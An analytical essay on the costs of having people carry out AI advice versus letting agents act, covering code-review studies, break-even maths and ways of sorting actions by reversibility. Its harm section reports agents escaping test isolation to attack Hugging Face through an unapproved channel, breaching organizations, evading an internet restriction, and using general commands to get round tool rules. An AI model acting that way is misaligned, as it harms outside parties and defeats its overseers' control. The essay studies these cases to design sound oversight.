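The fallback also has to work when someone needs it. Google's plant could run on its old rules because engineers had kept them. Pilots can fly a TCAS instruction by hand, but only if they stay in practice, so Airbus recommends training crews in both procedures. An open-ended advisor may recommend an action with no fallback, such as deleting records or publishing a document.

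These conditions depend on the job as well as the AI. Restarting a slow server meets all of them if the AI can restart only certain services, the memory graph shows the result within minutes, and an engineer can take over. If the same AI were asked to cut the company's computing bill over the next year, it might propose deleting old backups. That would reduce the bill within a month, but the company might not discover that it needed the backups until a disk failed two years later. Success at restarting servers would be little evidence that the AI could safely be allowed to delete backups.

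Engineers also had plenty of ways to test both systems before or during the handover. Google had two years of experience with the advisor, and each data centre supplied hundreds of new decisions a day. The TCAS researchers could simulate large numbers of encounters before changing any more aircraft. A company making a one-off decision, such as whether to buy a competitor, has neither a long record of similar decisions nor a reliable simulator to test the AI's advice on.

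## What autonomous execution costs in its place

When an agent performs the steps itself, nobody has to type commands or report results, but part of the time saved goes into checking the agent's work and fixing its mistakes. Occasionally the organization also has to deal with the consequences of an action nobody asked for. The estimate for the 20-step job includes only the checking, using an invented figure of 40 minutes.

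### Checking

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton (2026), is the largest study of how checking changes when companies adopt agents. It uses data from Jellyfish, whose software lets managers monitor their engineering teams. The August version covers 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes on GitHub, tasks in the project tracker Jira and calendar entries.

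Chen and Stratton worked out when each firm began using copilots and when it began using agents. They did this by combining direct records of AI use with GitHub activity, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*. They could separate the effect of agents from changes that affected every firm because firms adopted agents at different times. If one firm adopted agents in March and another in November, the second firm shows roughly what would have happened to the first between those months without agents.

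The paper's November revision includes data up to August 2026. Chris Woodruff, who writes about software development, summarizes the new results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). The August figures below come from UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*.

| Change after a firm adopted agents | August version (718 firms) | November version (655 firms) |
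|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +36% |
| Time from submission to merging (August) or approval (November) | +49% | +56% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +39% |
| Finished tasks in Jira | no significant change | +14% (borderline) |

The August version found much more code but no clear increase in finished work. Tasks hadn't become larger or more complex, so that doesn't explain where the extra code went. The November version does show an increase in finished tasks, but it is less than a third of the increase in code and might still be due to chance. Jellyfish wrote about a preliminary version, which also found no rise in features shipped, and suggested that it might be too early to measure the effect on finished work. That now looks like a reasonable guess, but the revision also changed the sample of firms.

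The 49 percent is an increase in elapsed time, though press reports often misleadingly describe it as review time. According to Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average for a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48. Most of that time is waiting, and the extra three and a half days are far more than the 130 minutes of elapsed time that the agent saved in the 20-step job.

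A moderate increase in pull requests can cause a much larger increase in waiting. UA.News reports that the share of pull requests needing changes nearly doubled. Suppose it rose from 10 to 20 percent, and each rejected change goes back for another review with the same chance of rejection. The average change would then need 1.25 reviews instead of 1.11. With 23 percent more changes arriving, reviewers would have 38 percent more reviews to do. By the queue formula, a reviewer who was busy 60 percent of the time would now be busy 83 percent of the time, and the average wait would more than triple. The actual increase in waiting was smaller, partly because firms increased the share of employees who review code by 14 percent.

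Chen and Stratton's estimates of labor, which Woodruff reports from the November version, are the most useful figures for attention time. Labor spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent, and labor spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. For a developer who used to spend 30 hours a week coding and 10 reviewing, that would mean 6.8 fewer hours of coding and 4.3 more of reviewing, so the added review would use up almost two thirds of the time saved on coding.

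Review labor also grew by 43 percent, while the number of lines of code grew by 44 percent. This supports Liang's assumption that checking time grows in proportion to the output, at least for code that people read. If each check took a fixed time, review labor should have grown more slowly than the code. The match could be a coincidence, since both figures are estimates.

### How much the gain depends on checking

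The firms in the study apparently didn't merge more code by reading less of it, since reviewers left more comments and sent back more changes, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had expected most teams to start approving code without reading it, but he withdrew that claim after seeing these results. He points out, though, that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports don't measure outages.

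So the gain a company measures from agents depends on how much its people still check. In the 20-step job, the agent saves 40 of the person's 80 minutes if the check takes 40. It saves 70 if the check takes 10, and nothing if the check takes 80. A company that stops checking will report the largest saving, but the errors it no longer catches will cause problems later. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 58 percent by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341 percent. These results shouldn't be read as forecasts, but they explain why companies will want to shorten reviews.

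Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because a new employee can't do this work until they have learned the system. People already familiar with the code carried out 83 percent of the reviews in the November data, compared with the 17 percent expected if firms picked reviewers at random.

AI has so far taken over only part of the checking. By March 2026, 80 percent of the firms used AI tools for code review, but agents left only 23 percent of the review comments. An AI that checks its own code may also miss the same mistakes it missed when writing it. In a survey of 377 engineers and team leaders by the publication LeadDev, reported by Inc. Russia, about 47 percent said their companies have agents check code that the same systems wrote.

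The study has several weaknesses as a measure of agents' effects. As with the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed, whatever led a firm to adopt agents may also have raised its output. By March 2026, 95 percent of the firms had agents, which left few firms without them for comparison in the latest months. Agents submitted only 10.8 percent of the merge requests, so the averages describe firms where people still submitted most of them. The paper also hasn't been peer reviewed.

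Demirer and colleagues likewise found much smaller gains in finished software than in commits. LinearB, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, analyzed 2.7 million pull requests from 253 organizations. According to ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, agents' pull requests waited more than five times as long for review as the others. One reason ETN gives is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to make sure someone reviews it. The example of the 20-step job left out any wait before the check, but an agent that finishes in half an hour doesn't help a customer much if its work then waits a week for review.

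Checking also takes up the time of people who don't use the agent. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' use of AI, asked respondents how many hours their own tools had saved or added. It notes that the answers leave out time spent on colleagues' AI-generated material. A developer could truthfully report saving five hours in a week even if a colleague spent six hours reviewing the result.

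### Repair

Checking finds problems that someone or something then has to fix. METR measured this in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025). It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects that were part of its developer trial. It judged the results first by running the tests that the projects' developers had written for the same tasks, then by having people read the code and decide whether the project could merge it.

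The agent's code passed the tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was ready to merge, because it lacked tests or documentation or didn't meet the project's standards. METR estimated that making a passing change ready to merge would take a developer 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

If a developer repairs each change that passes the tests and redoes the others by hand, the average task takes 0.38 × 1/3 + 0.62 × 1 = 0.75 of the time it would take without the agent. That is a saving of 25 percent, before counting the time the developer spends reading the agent's code. A company that looked only at the tests would conclude that the agent did 38 percent of the work. The calculation leaves out any code a developer could reuse from failed attempts, which would probably increase the saving, and 18 tasks are too few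 for a precise estimate.

METR followed this up in March 2026 with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench is a popular benchmark in which coding agents fix real problems in open-source projects and automatic tests check the fixes. Four maintainers of projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how often maintainers reject human code that a project had accepted. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code in response to the reviewer's comments. The result therefore shows how often the first version needs more work, much of which a good agent might do itself.

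If the agent does the repairs, the person still has to describe what is wrong and check the new version. The person therefore spends time checking instead of fixing, which is often worthwhile.

More recent figures come from OpenAI, which announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the agent's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention. The figure doesn't show how long the interventions took, and each could have been anything from a one-sentence correction to an hour of debugging.

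Even short interventions can cause long delays. If an agent starts a six-hour task at 5 p.m. and gets stuck after an hour, it may wait 15 hours for a two-minute answer. An organization that runs long jobs overnight should expect this fairly often if its success rates are like OpenAI's.

Workers' own accounts suggest that they often spend time fixing AI output. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 67 respondents described how they had lost time when using agents. Forty-nine percent mentioned output that was wrong, plausible but wrong, or low in quality, and 18 percent mentioned the work of verifying it. In a survey of 705 developers by the outsourcing company BairesDev, reported by Inc. Russia, 52 percent said they now spend more time fixing AI errors. None of these figures measures how much time was spent, and METR's trial is a reason to be careful with self-reports about time.

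Some of agents' work is abandoned rather than repaired. In LinearB's data, even the best-performing organizations merged only 79 percent of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92 percent of people's. The weaker organizations merged only 37 percent of agents' requests. An abandoned change isn't always a loss, because agents make it easy to try things that a person would never have attempted. But if someone spent 20 minutes reviewing the change first, that time should be counted against autonomous execution.

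Other faults appear only after release, and the evidence on them conflicts. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, a research program on software delivery, which found that teams using more AI delivered more but had less stable software. Chen and Stratton found no significant rise in bug reports. DORA's finding is only an association, and a bug count can miss a serious outage, so neither is conclusive. Agarwal and colleagues found that code became more complex after projects adopted agents, which could raise repair costs much later.

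Not all of this repair is due to autonomy, because an advisor also writes code that doesn't meet a project's standards. But a person who carries out each step may notice a mistake at step 3, when it takes four minutes to correct. If an agent makes the same mistake and doesn't notice, 17 more steps may depend on it by the time someone checks.

### Harm

An agent can also do something outside its permission. In 2026, several such cases affected real organizations.

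The largest incident happened in July, during a test of how well OpenAI's agents could attack computer systems. The agents were supposed to stay isolated, but they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

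At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests it had misconfigured. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports that these tests went back to April and that code from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Later that month, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a restriction on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reports that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

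Autonomous execution can cause delays. After a serious incident, a company has to investigate, inform the people affected and often stop other agents until it understands what went wrong. Stopping those agents also delays work unrelated to the incident.

Human execution would probably have prevented most of this, because a person would have had to carry out the intrusion. Even someone who rarely caught harmful recommendations would have been an obstacle, because people work slowly. Passing on 70,000 messages by hand, at four minutes each, would take one person more than two years of full-time work. But these incidents happened in laboratories that were testing or training very capable models, several of them on tasks that involved attacking computers. They show that such harm is possible, but they give almost no information about how often an agent that restarts servers will cause it.

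The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has published a count. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, which is 8 percent of runs. It would be a mistake to multiply that 8 percent by the number of jobs an organization gives its agents, for several reasons:

- The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the model. The count shows what the model may do without them, and an ordinary customer has them.
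- Evaluators usually pick tasks in which a model has the opportunity to overstep, since other tasks would reveal little. Most office work offers fewer opportunities.
- A run in a test can be much longer or shorter than a job at a company, and the risk presumably grows with the number of actions.
- An unsanctioned action isn't necessarily a harmful one. Reading a file outside the task and deleting it would each count once.

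The test had only 122 runs, so the true share of runs in which an agent oversteps under the test's conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 percent. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, but a large company may run more jobs in a day than the institute ran in the whole test, so even a far lower rate could produce incidents. The count is best used as evidence that the rate isn't zero when safeguards fail. The 19 actions occurred in only 10 runs, about two per affected run, so an agent that oversteps once may well do so again before it stops.

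### Why speed makes the losses larger

How much damage a fault does often depends on how many actions follow it before someone looks. If $m$ agents each perform $g$ actions an hour, and $t$ hours pass before anyone notices, then

$$\text{actions before anyone looks} = m \times g \times t$$

The agent in the 20-step job performs 40 actions an hour. If it works through a queue of such jobs from 5 p.m. until 9 a.m., it performs 640 actions, and ten agents perform 6,400. A person who carries out the same advice performs at most six actions an hour on one job, sees the result of each, and performs none overnight.

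If each action deletes ten customer records by mistake, an hour of human execution deletes 60 records, and a night of unwatched work by ten agents deletes 64,000. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake, so all ten agents may be deleting records at once. Ten engineers would be less likely to misread an instruction in the same way, and one of them might mention the problem to the others.

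Faster review doesn't prevent some losses. If an agent wipes the only copy of a database in one action, a review five minutes later is as useless as one the next morning. Later checks can limit harm that accumulates, but only a restriction or an approval beforehand can prevent harm from a single action.

A problem can go unnoticed for days, even at a company with good reason to watch for it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident dates the attack to July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found only on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. Automatic monitoring can shorten the delay to minutes, as it does in Google's cooling system, but only for faults that someone defined in advance.

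### What to add to the agent's side

An organization comparing the two arrangements can record these costs for each job. The last column shows which term of the cost formula each cost belongs to.

| Entry | How to measure it | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Minutes each reviewer spends, including people on other teams | Attention and elapsed time |
| Waiting for the check | Time from the agent's finish until someone starts reviewing, and between rounds of review | Elapsed time |
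| Help during the run | Length of each intervention, and how long the agent waited for it | Attention and elapsed time |
| Repair before acceptance | Minutes spent fixing, describing faults or redoing failed work | Attention and elapsed time |
| Faults found later | Hours spent on defects, reversals and outages that someone traces to the job within, say, 90 days | Expected loss |
| Actions outside permission | Comparison of the agent's log with its permissions, with the damage and the time until someone noticed | Expected loss |
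| Safeguards | Monthly cost of monitoring, restricted test systems and backups, divided by the number of jobs | Added to the AI's bill |
| Running the AI | The provider's charges, including failed and repeated runs | The AI's bill |

Without the same records for human execution, the comparison will be unfair to autonomous execution. Acting on an AI's advice can also lead to repairs and outages, and running the advisor also costs money.

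Few companies seem to keep such records. CloudBees, which sells software delivery tools, surveyed 450 IT leaders in the UK, France and Germany for *AI coding tools speed up development but fail to cut costs* (2026). When budgeting for AI, 83 percent counted the price of licenses, but only 38 percent counted review time and 31 percent counted repairs. Fifty-one percent budgeted nothing for later failures. In the LeadDev survey, only 22 percent said their companies track defects found after release. CloudBees and LinearB both profit when companies believe they need better tools for this, but their numbers are at least consistent with the LeadDev survey.

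Adding the missing entries can change a comparison. Suppose that, beyond what human execution would need, half of the agent's 20-step jobs need ten minutes of help and a third need 30 minutes of repair. That adds an average of 5 + 10 = 15 minutes per job, so the agent's job takes 55 minutes of attention instead of 40, and the ratio falls from 2.0 to about 1.5.

The agent still saves 25 minutes per job, but rare incidents could cancel that out. If an incident takes 5,000 minutes of work to fix, one incident per 200 jobs is enough to erase the saving (5,000 / 25 = 200). A rate this low is hard to measure. If $n$ jobs pass without an incident, one can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. An organization would therefore need about 600 jobs without an incident to rule out a rate of one in 200 at that confidence level, and it would have to start counting again if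 it gave the agent a new model or wider permissions.

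## Lowering the cost and deciding whether to pay it

An organization can make human execution much cheaper than in the 20-step job, but most ways of doing so also remove some of the protection that having a person carry out the steps was meant to provide.

### Ways to make human execution cheaper

| Change | What it reduces | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches of steps | Elapsed time, because the job waits for the person less often | The AI can't use one result to choose the next step, and a bad step can spoil the ones after it |
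| Ready-to-run scripts | Attention time, and losses from typing errors | Pauses in which the person might notice something going wrong |
| Forms that copy values automatically | Losses from execution errors | The person no longer handles each value, so a wrong one may slip through |
| More executors | Elapsed time | Each person's knowledge of the earlier steps |
| Cheaper executors | The price of a minute of attention | Skill at recognizing bad advice |
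| Checklists | Losses from skipped steps and missed errors | Little protection, but they take time and people may start ticking boxes by habit |
| Letting the machine do reversible steps | Attention time and elapsed time | The chance to stop a bad reversible step before it happens |

If the AI sends five steps at a time, the 20-step job involves four waits for the engineer instead of 20. This cuts the elapsed time from 200 minutes to 120 but saves the engineer hardly any work. Batches suit jobs like installing the same update on a list of servers, but they are much less suited to finding a fault, because each result changes what to try next.

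Scripts instead reduce the time the engineer spends performing actions, which is two of the four minutes spent on each step. If running a script cuts that to 15 seconds, the engineer's total time falls from 80 minutes to 45, close to the 40 minutes of checking that the agent needs. The script should stop at the first step that fails, as an engineer typing the commands would.

A form can send the recommended memory limit of 4096 straight to the server, so nobody can mistype it as 409. Suppose this reduces the share of sound advice that people carry out incorrectly from 3 percent to 1 percent, while they still catch half of the advisor's errors. If the advisor is wrong 10 percent of the time, failures fall from 7.7 to 5.9 percent. If it is wrong 2 percent of the time, they fall from 3.9 percent to just under 2 percent, about the same as with an agent. Of the options in the table, forms probably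 offer the most benefit for the effort, though a form that accepts only the AI's value would also stop the engineer from correcting it.

A second executor helps most when the first is very busy. By the usual queue formulas, if one person is busy 80 percent of the time, four-minute requests wait 16 minutes on average, and adding a colleague cuts the wait to less than a minute. Each person is then idle 60 percent of the time, so a second executor is worthwhile only if delay is expensive or they both have other work they can interrupt.

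Hiring a cheaper person to carry out the steps can save money but lose the protection the company wanted. A technician paid $30 an hour can carry out the 20 steps for $40, while an engineer paid $90 an hour costs $60 just to check the agent's work. But if the technician catches only 20 percent of advice errors instead of 50, the failure rate with the worse advisor rises to 10.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the agent.

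An engineer using a checklist might confirm before each step that this is the right server, that a recent backup exists and that they know how to undo the change. At 30 seconds per step, the checklist adds ten minutes, or $15 of the engineer's time, to the 20-step job. If a failure costs $1,000, the checklist has to prevent failures in 1.5 percent of jobs to be worth using. It is easier to justify if people use it only before the few steps they can't undo.

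### Letting the machine do the reversible steps

Suppose 15 of the 20 steps only read information or make changes that are easy to undo, so the agent can safely perform them. The engineer performs the other five, which takes 20 minutes of work, and then spends 30 minutes checking the agent's 15. The job now takes 50 minutes of the engineer's attention instead of 80, and about 103 minutes of elapsed time instead of 200.

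The saving could be larger still, since irreversible actions seem to be rare. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, only 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions by customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, a person who performed only the irreversible steps would perform about one for every six 20-step jobs. But Claude classified the actions and had to judge each one in isolation, so it could have missed cases where a series of steps does permanent harm even though each looks harmless alone.

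For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 40 percent of the reports that showed whether the user could recover from the harm, the user could not. People are more likely to report a disaster than a minor nuisance, so this figure can't be applied to all agents' mistakes. But the reports do show that work on ordinary files is often less reversible than users assume, usually because no backup exists.

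An organization can make more steps reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent continues working with the changed files, while the originals stay as they were. After each command, the system shows the agent what changed and lets it return to an earlier state. At the end, the user reviews all the remaining changes and keeps or discards them.

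On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions for the user. In 11 other tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, the harmful changes seemed to fit the goal, so only the user's final review could stop them.

Holding back changes doesn't work for everything. Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a password, so YoloFS asks the user before allowing access to sensitive files. YoloFS also has no control over emails the agent has sent or payments it has made.

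### The executor in name only

Batches and scripts have a limit. Suppose an advisor writes a 200-line script for an engineer to run. Reading it carefully, at ten seconds a line, takes 33 minutes, while running it takes one minute. An engineer who runs it unread catches no advice errors and makes hardly any execution errors, so the failure rate is about the advisor's error rate. This is autonomous execution with an added delay, even though the records show that a person performed every action.

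Shorter commands can have the same problem. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks permission to run a Python setup file. The command is a few words long and looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. The engineer wouldn't learn any more by typing the command by hand. It would help to divide the script into stages and have each stage list its changes before making them.

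People often don't read even the text in front of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and approved or refused its actions. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The share was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

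Anthropic sells the agent and wanted to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a wiped disk would have hurt nobody, and they approved commands instead of performing them. An engineer who types a command into their own company's server may well be more careful. But the experiment had plenty of participants and measured what they did, so it is a good reason to doubt any catch rate an organization hasn't measured itself.

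### The break-even in money

At $90 an hour, the 80 minutes of attention under human execution cost $120, and the agent's 40 minutes cost $60. Suppose the agent's jobs fail 10 percent of the time and human execution lowers this to 7.7 percent. Leaving delay aside, the extra $60 buys a reduction of 2.3 percentage points, so it is worth paying if a failure costs more than

$$\frac{60}{0.023} \approx \$2{,}600$$

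Human execution also makes the job take 130 minutes longer. If $d$ is the cost of a minute's delay, the threshold becomes

$$\text{break-even cost of a failure} = \frac{60 + 130d}{0.023}$$

| Cost of an hour's delay | Human execution pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|
| $0 | $2,600 |
| $6 | $3,200 |
| $30 | $5,400 |
| $90 | $11,100 |
| $600 | $59,100 |

When a slow server loses $600 of sales an hour, having a person carry out the fix makes sense only if a failure would be a serious accident. The first row is about right for an overnight job that nobody needs before morning.

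These failure rates are per job. If they applied to each of the 20 steps instead, human execution would prevent 0.46 failures per job on average, and the threshold without delay would fall to about $130.

The calculation also assumes that failures do their damage before anyone checks the agent's work. This is true if the agent emails customers or deletes files as it goes. If the final check stops some failures before they do harm, human execution prevents less additional harm. A check that stops a tenth of them reduces the agent's failure rate to 9 percent and raises the threshold from $2,600 to about $4,600. If the check stops more than 23 percent of them, the agent fails less often than the person, and no threshold exists.

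The catch rate matters at least as much. The 7.7 percent failure rate is based on the person catching half of the advice errors. With this advisor, they have to catch more than 27 percent for human execution to reduce failures overall. If they caught 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did, and still spoiled 3 percent of sound advice, human execution would fail 11.3 percent of the time, and the company would be paying $60 a job for more failures than it would have without it.

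If an advisor is wrong only 2 percent of the time, human execution raises the failure rate from 2 to 3.9 percent, so the case for it weakens as the harm from each failure grows. It can be justified only if failures under human execution are less severe on average than failures without it.

Suppose an ordinary failure costs $500 and one advice error in 20 is a disaster. Disasters then threaten one job in 1,000, and the person stops 90 percent of them. Human execution costs $60 in attention and about $10 in additional ordinary failures per job, so it is worth paying for only if a disaster costs more than about $78,000 ($70 / 0.0009). The person's own slips must also very rarely cause disasters, since if one in 33 did, the person would cause as many disasters as they prevent.

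If only one of the 20 steps can cause a disaster, having a person perform just that step takes four minutes, costs $6, and adds less than a dollar's worth of ordinary failures. This lowers the threshold from $78,000 to about $7,500. It therefore makes little sense to choose one arrangement for a whole job or company when the actions in it differ so much.

### Sorting the actions

The first step is to list the actions that the AI might propose and record four things about each:

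- whether anyone can undo it, and at what cost
- how much it could lose in the worst plausible case
- how quickly its value falls while it waits
- how many there are in a week

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) propose a draft framework for banks with 12 classes of action, ordered roughly by how hard they are to reverse. Reading records, calculating and drafting text come first. Messages to customers are hard to reverse, and payments are irreversible. Changes to permissions and the creation of other agents come last, and these can expand what the AI can do. The researchers point out that a fully autonomous agent that can only read is less risky, judged by its actions alone, than a copilot that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval.

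Several systems already sort actions like this while they run. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some actions, always allows others, and sends the rest to a person, depending on reversibility and possible damage. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents share work on the web, uses an AI model to judge whether an action needs approval. The model is instructed to require approval for purchases, emails and submitted forms, but not for ordinary searches, and to ask when it is unsure. An organization can sort actions the same way to decide which ones a person should perform.

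The next step is to assign an arrangement to each class. A company that runs servers could reasonably start with the following.

| Class of action | Example | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible, small loss, frequent | Reading logs, running tests | The machine acts, and a person checks a sample |
| Reversible, larger loss | Changing a server's settings | The machine acts, and a person checks soon afterwards |
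| Irreversible, small loss | Sending a routine notice to a customer | A person approves, and the machine acts |
| Irreversible, large loss, rare, not urgent | Deleting old backups | A person acts, using a checklist |
| Irreversible, large loss, urgent | Shutting down a machine that can't save its data | The machine acts within limits that people set and test beforehand |
| Irreversible, large loss, frequent | Thousands of payments a day | The machine acts below a fixed limit, and a person handles the exceptions |

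In the last two classes, a person who had to carry out every action would be too slow or overworked to provide much protection. Hsu and colleagues argue that an autonomous system with a well-tested safe state can be safer than one that relies on an inattentive person to take over.

For rare and dangerous actions, having a person carry out the action has an advantage over having them approve it, and this advantage doesn't depend on how carefully they read. If only the engineer has the password for deleting backups, the AI can't find another way to delete them. But an agent that already has access and needs only permission may find a way around a refusal. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents used general-purpose commands to get around rules that covered only their built-in tools. For example, an agent that couldn't open a file with a built-in tool could read it with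 a general-purpose command.

Anthropic also relies on people to carry out a small class of actions. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Some people sort their work like this without a formal procedure. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who runs three or four sessions at once and lets the agent act without approval in all his own coding. When it reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review himself, because mistakes there would affect another team.

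### Signs of a wrong choice

The easiest sign of overload to see is a growing queue. If proposals wait longer each week, the organization is asking people to perform or approve too many actions. It can let the AI carry out the most reversible ones or add people. If the AI's finished work is waiting for a final check, the organization may have given the AI more work than it can review.

Near-total acceptance is harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of requests to act, and most of those requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's proposed plans, so they seem willing to disagree when the question is worth their time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

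Hsu and colleagues suggest tracking how long people take over each approval and how often they edit or reject a proposal. They also recommend drills with planted errors to measure how often people catch them. If, according to the logs, people accept everything by reflex, the framework classifies the agent by actual practice, as one that acts without approval for each action. The same rule would be sensible when people carry out an AI's recommendations. If they run every script within seconds of getting it, the organization should count them as unwatched agents when it estimates its risks.

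Workarounds are the clearest sign that an arrangement takes more effort than people will put up with. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let it run certain commands without asking, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 80 involved users who had approved actions automatically. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

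A rule that people evade can be worse than a weaker rule that they follow. An organization that discovers workarounds should first ask which actions people were trying to speed up. If those actions are reversible, it can officially let the AI take them and keep the stricter rule for the rest.

The last step is to set a date for measuring again. The error rate of the advice, the catch rate and the waiting times all change, and the example with the 2 percent advisor shows that a better model can turn a good arrangement into a bad one. Hsu and colleagues would give each assessment an expiry date and end it sooner after certain changes, such as a new use for the agent, access to more dangerous actions, the loss of an important safeguard, or a new model or harness that could behave differently. For coding agents, three months or the next change of model, whichever comes first, seems about right.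 The review should be able to move actions in either direction, because otherwise each measurement becomes another chance to loosen the rules.

### Whether competition will make the decision

A company may do all of this carefully and still be forced by competition to use agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will push people out of the loop. In the 20-step job, a company that has people carry out the advice pays twice as much for their attention and finishes 130 minutes later. Customers who care about price and speed will go to a rival that uses agents. Branwen adds that companies may eventually prefer an agent that is worse in many ways but much faster or cheaper. He expects rivalry between armies to push people out of the loop too. He notes that the US Air Force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational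 pressure was leading those pilots to approve decisions without scrutiny.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that software is moving in the direction he predicted. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. New users of Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with 750 sessions of experience. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individuals and small teams. The company says that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, though keen users may have been more productive anyway.

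These figures show that people choose agents, but not that those who keep a person in the loop go out of business. In early 2026, 73 percent of the actions by customers' agents still seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic concluded that people were giving agents less freedom than the models could handle, which is hard to reconcile with very strong competitive pressure. Experienced users had replaced approval with a different kind of supervision, and they interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where tests make mistakes unusually easy to find.

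In the discussion of his 2023 post *GPT as an intelligence forklift*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak replied to Branwen that the difference between tools and agents is more about specialization than competition. A forklift makes its driver stronger without having goals of its own, and he argues that a language model can add intelligence to a person or an agent in the same way. He estimates that 99.9 percent of the computing power that went into the models of the time went to learning to predict text. An AI couldn't take trillions of training steps if it had to act in the world and wait for a result each time, so he expects most of an agent's intelligence to come from a part that isn't an agent.

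This answers Branwen's claim that agents will be more intelligent than advisors, but not his economic argument. Barak says he isn't claiming that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits, or that people must always stay in the loop. His figure is also from 2023, and AI companies have since put much more computing power into training models by trial and error.

Products from 2025 and 2026 support part of his view, since the same model often serves as both advisor and agent. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, for example, Copilot users could choose the model that ran the agent. A company that insists on human execution therefore doesn't have to accept a less intelligent AI. But using the same model for both roles also makes it very easy to switch from advisor to agent. One commenter on Barak's post replied that people can readily turn a text predictor into an agent and have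 competitive reasons to do so.

Liability and regulation could slow the change, as Branwen concedes. If a company has to pay for the harm its AI does to others, failures cost it more, and human execution becomes worth paying for in more jobs. With the 10 percent advisor, raising the cost of a failure from $1,000 to $5,000 would make human execution worth its extra $60. With the 2 percent advisor, the same increase would make human execution less worthwhile unless the person prevents the worst failures. Liability therefore gives companies a reason to use whatever reduces harm, which may be an automatic check instead of a person.

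Kai's case suggests that this is already happening. Before auto mode existed, he built a prototype that sent sensitive actions to a person, because the company's security and legal staff considered skipping approval altogether too risky. He dropped the project once auto mode gave the company an automatic alternative it could accept. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for its largest customers so their administrators had time to review it, but planned to make it their default soon afterwards.

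Regulation was still patchy in 2026, even in banking. Hsu, a former head of the main US regulator of national banks, and his colleagues note that the guidance US regulators issued in April on the risks of banks' models excludes generative AI and agents. They worry that a serious accident would force regulators to respond before they have a good way to tell safe agents from dangerous ones. A rule written in those circumstances might well require a person to perform every action, even when requiring one does more harm than good.

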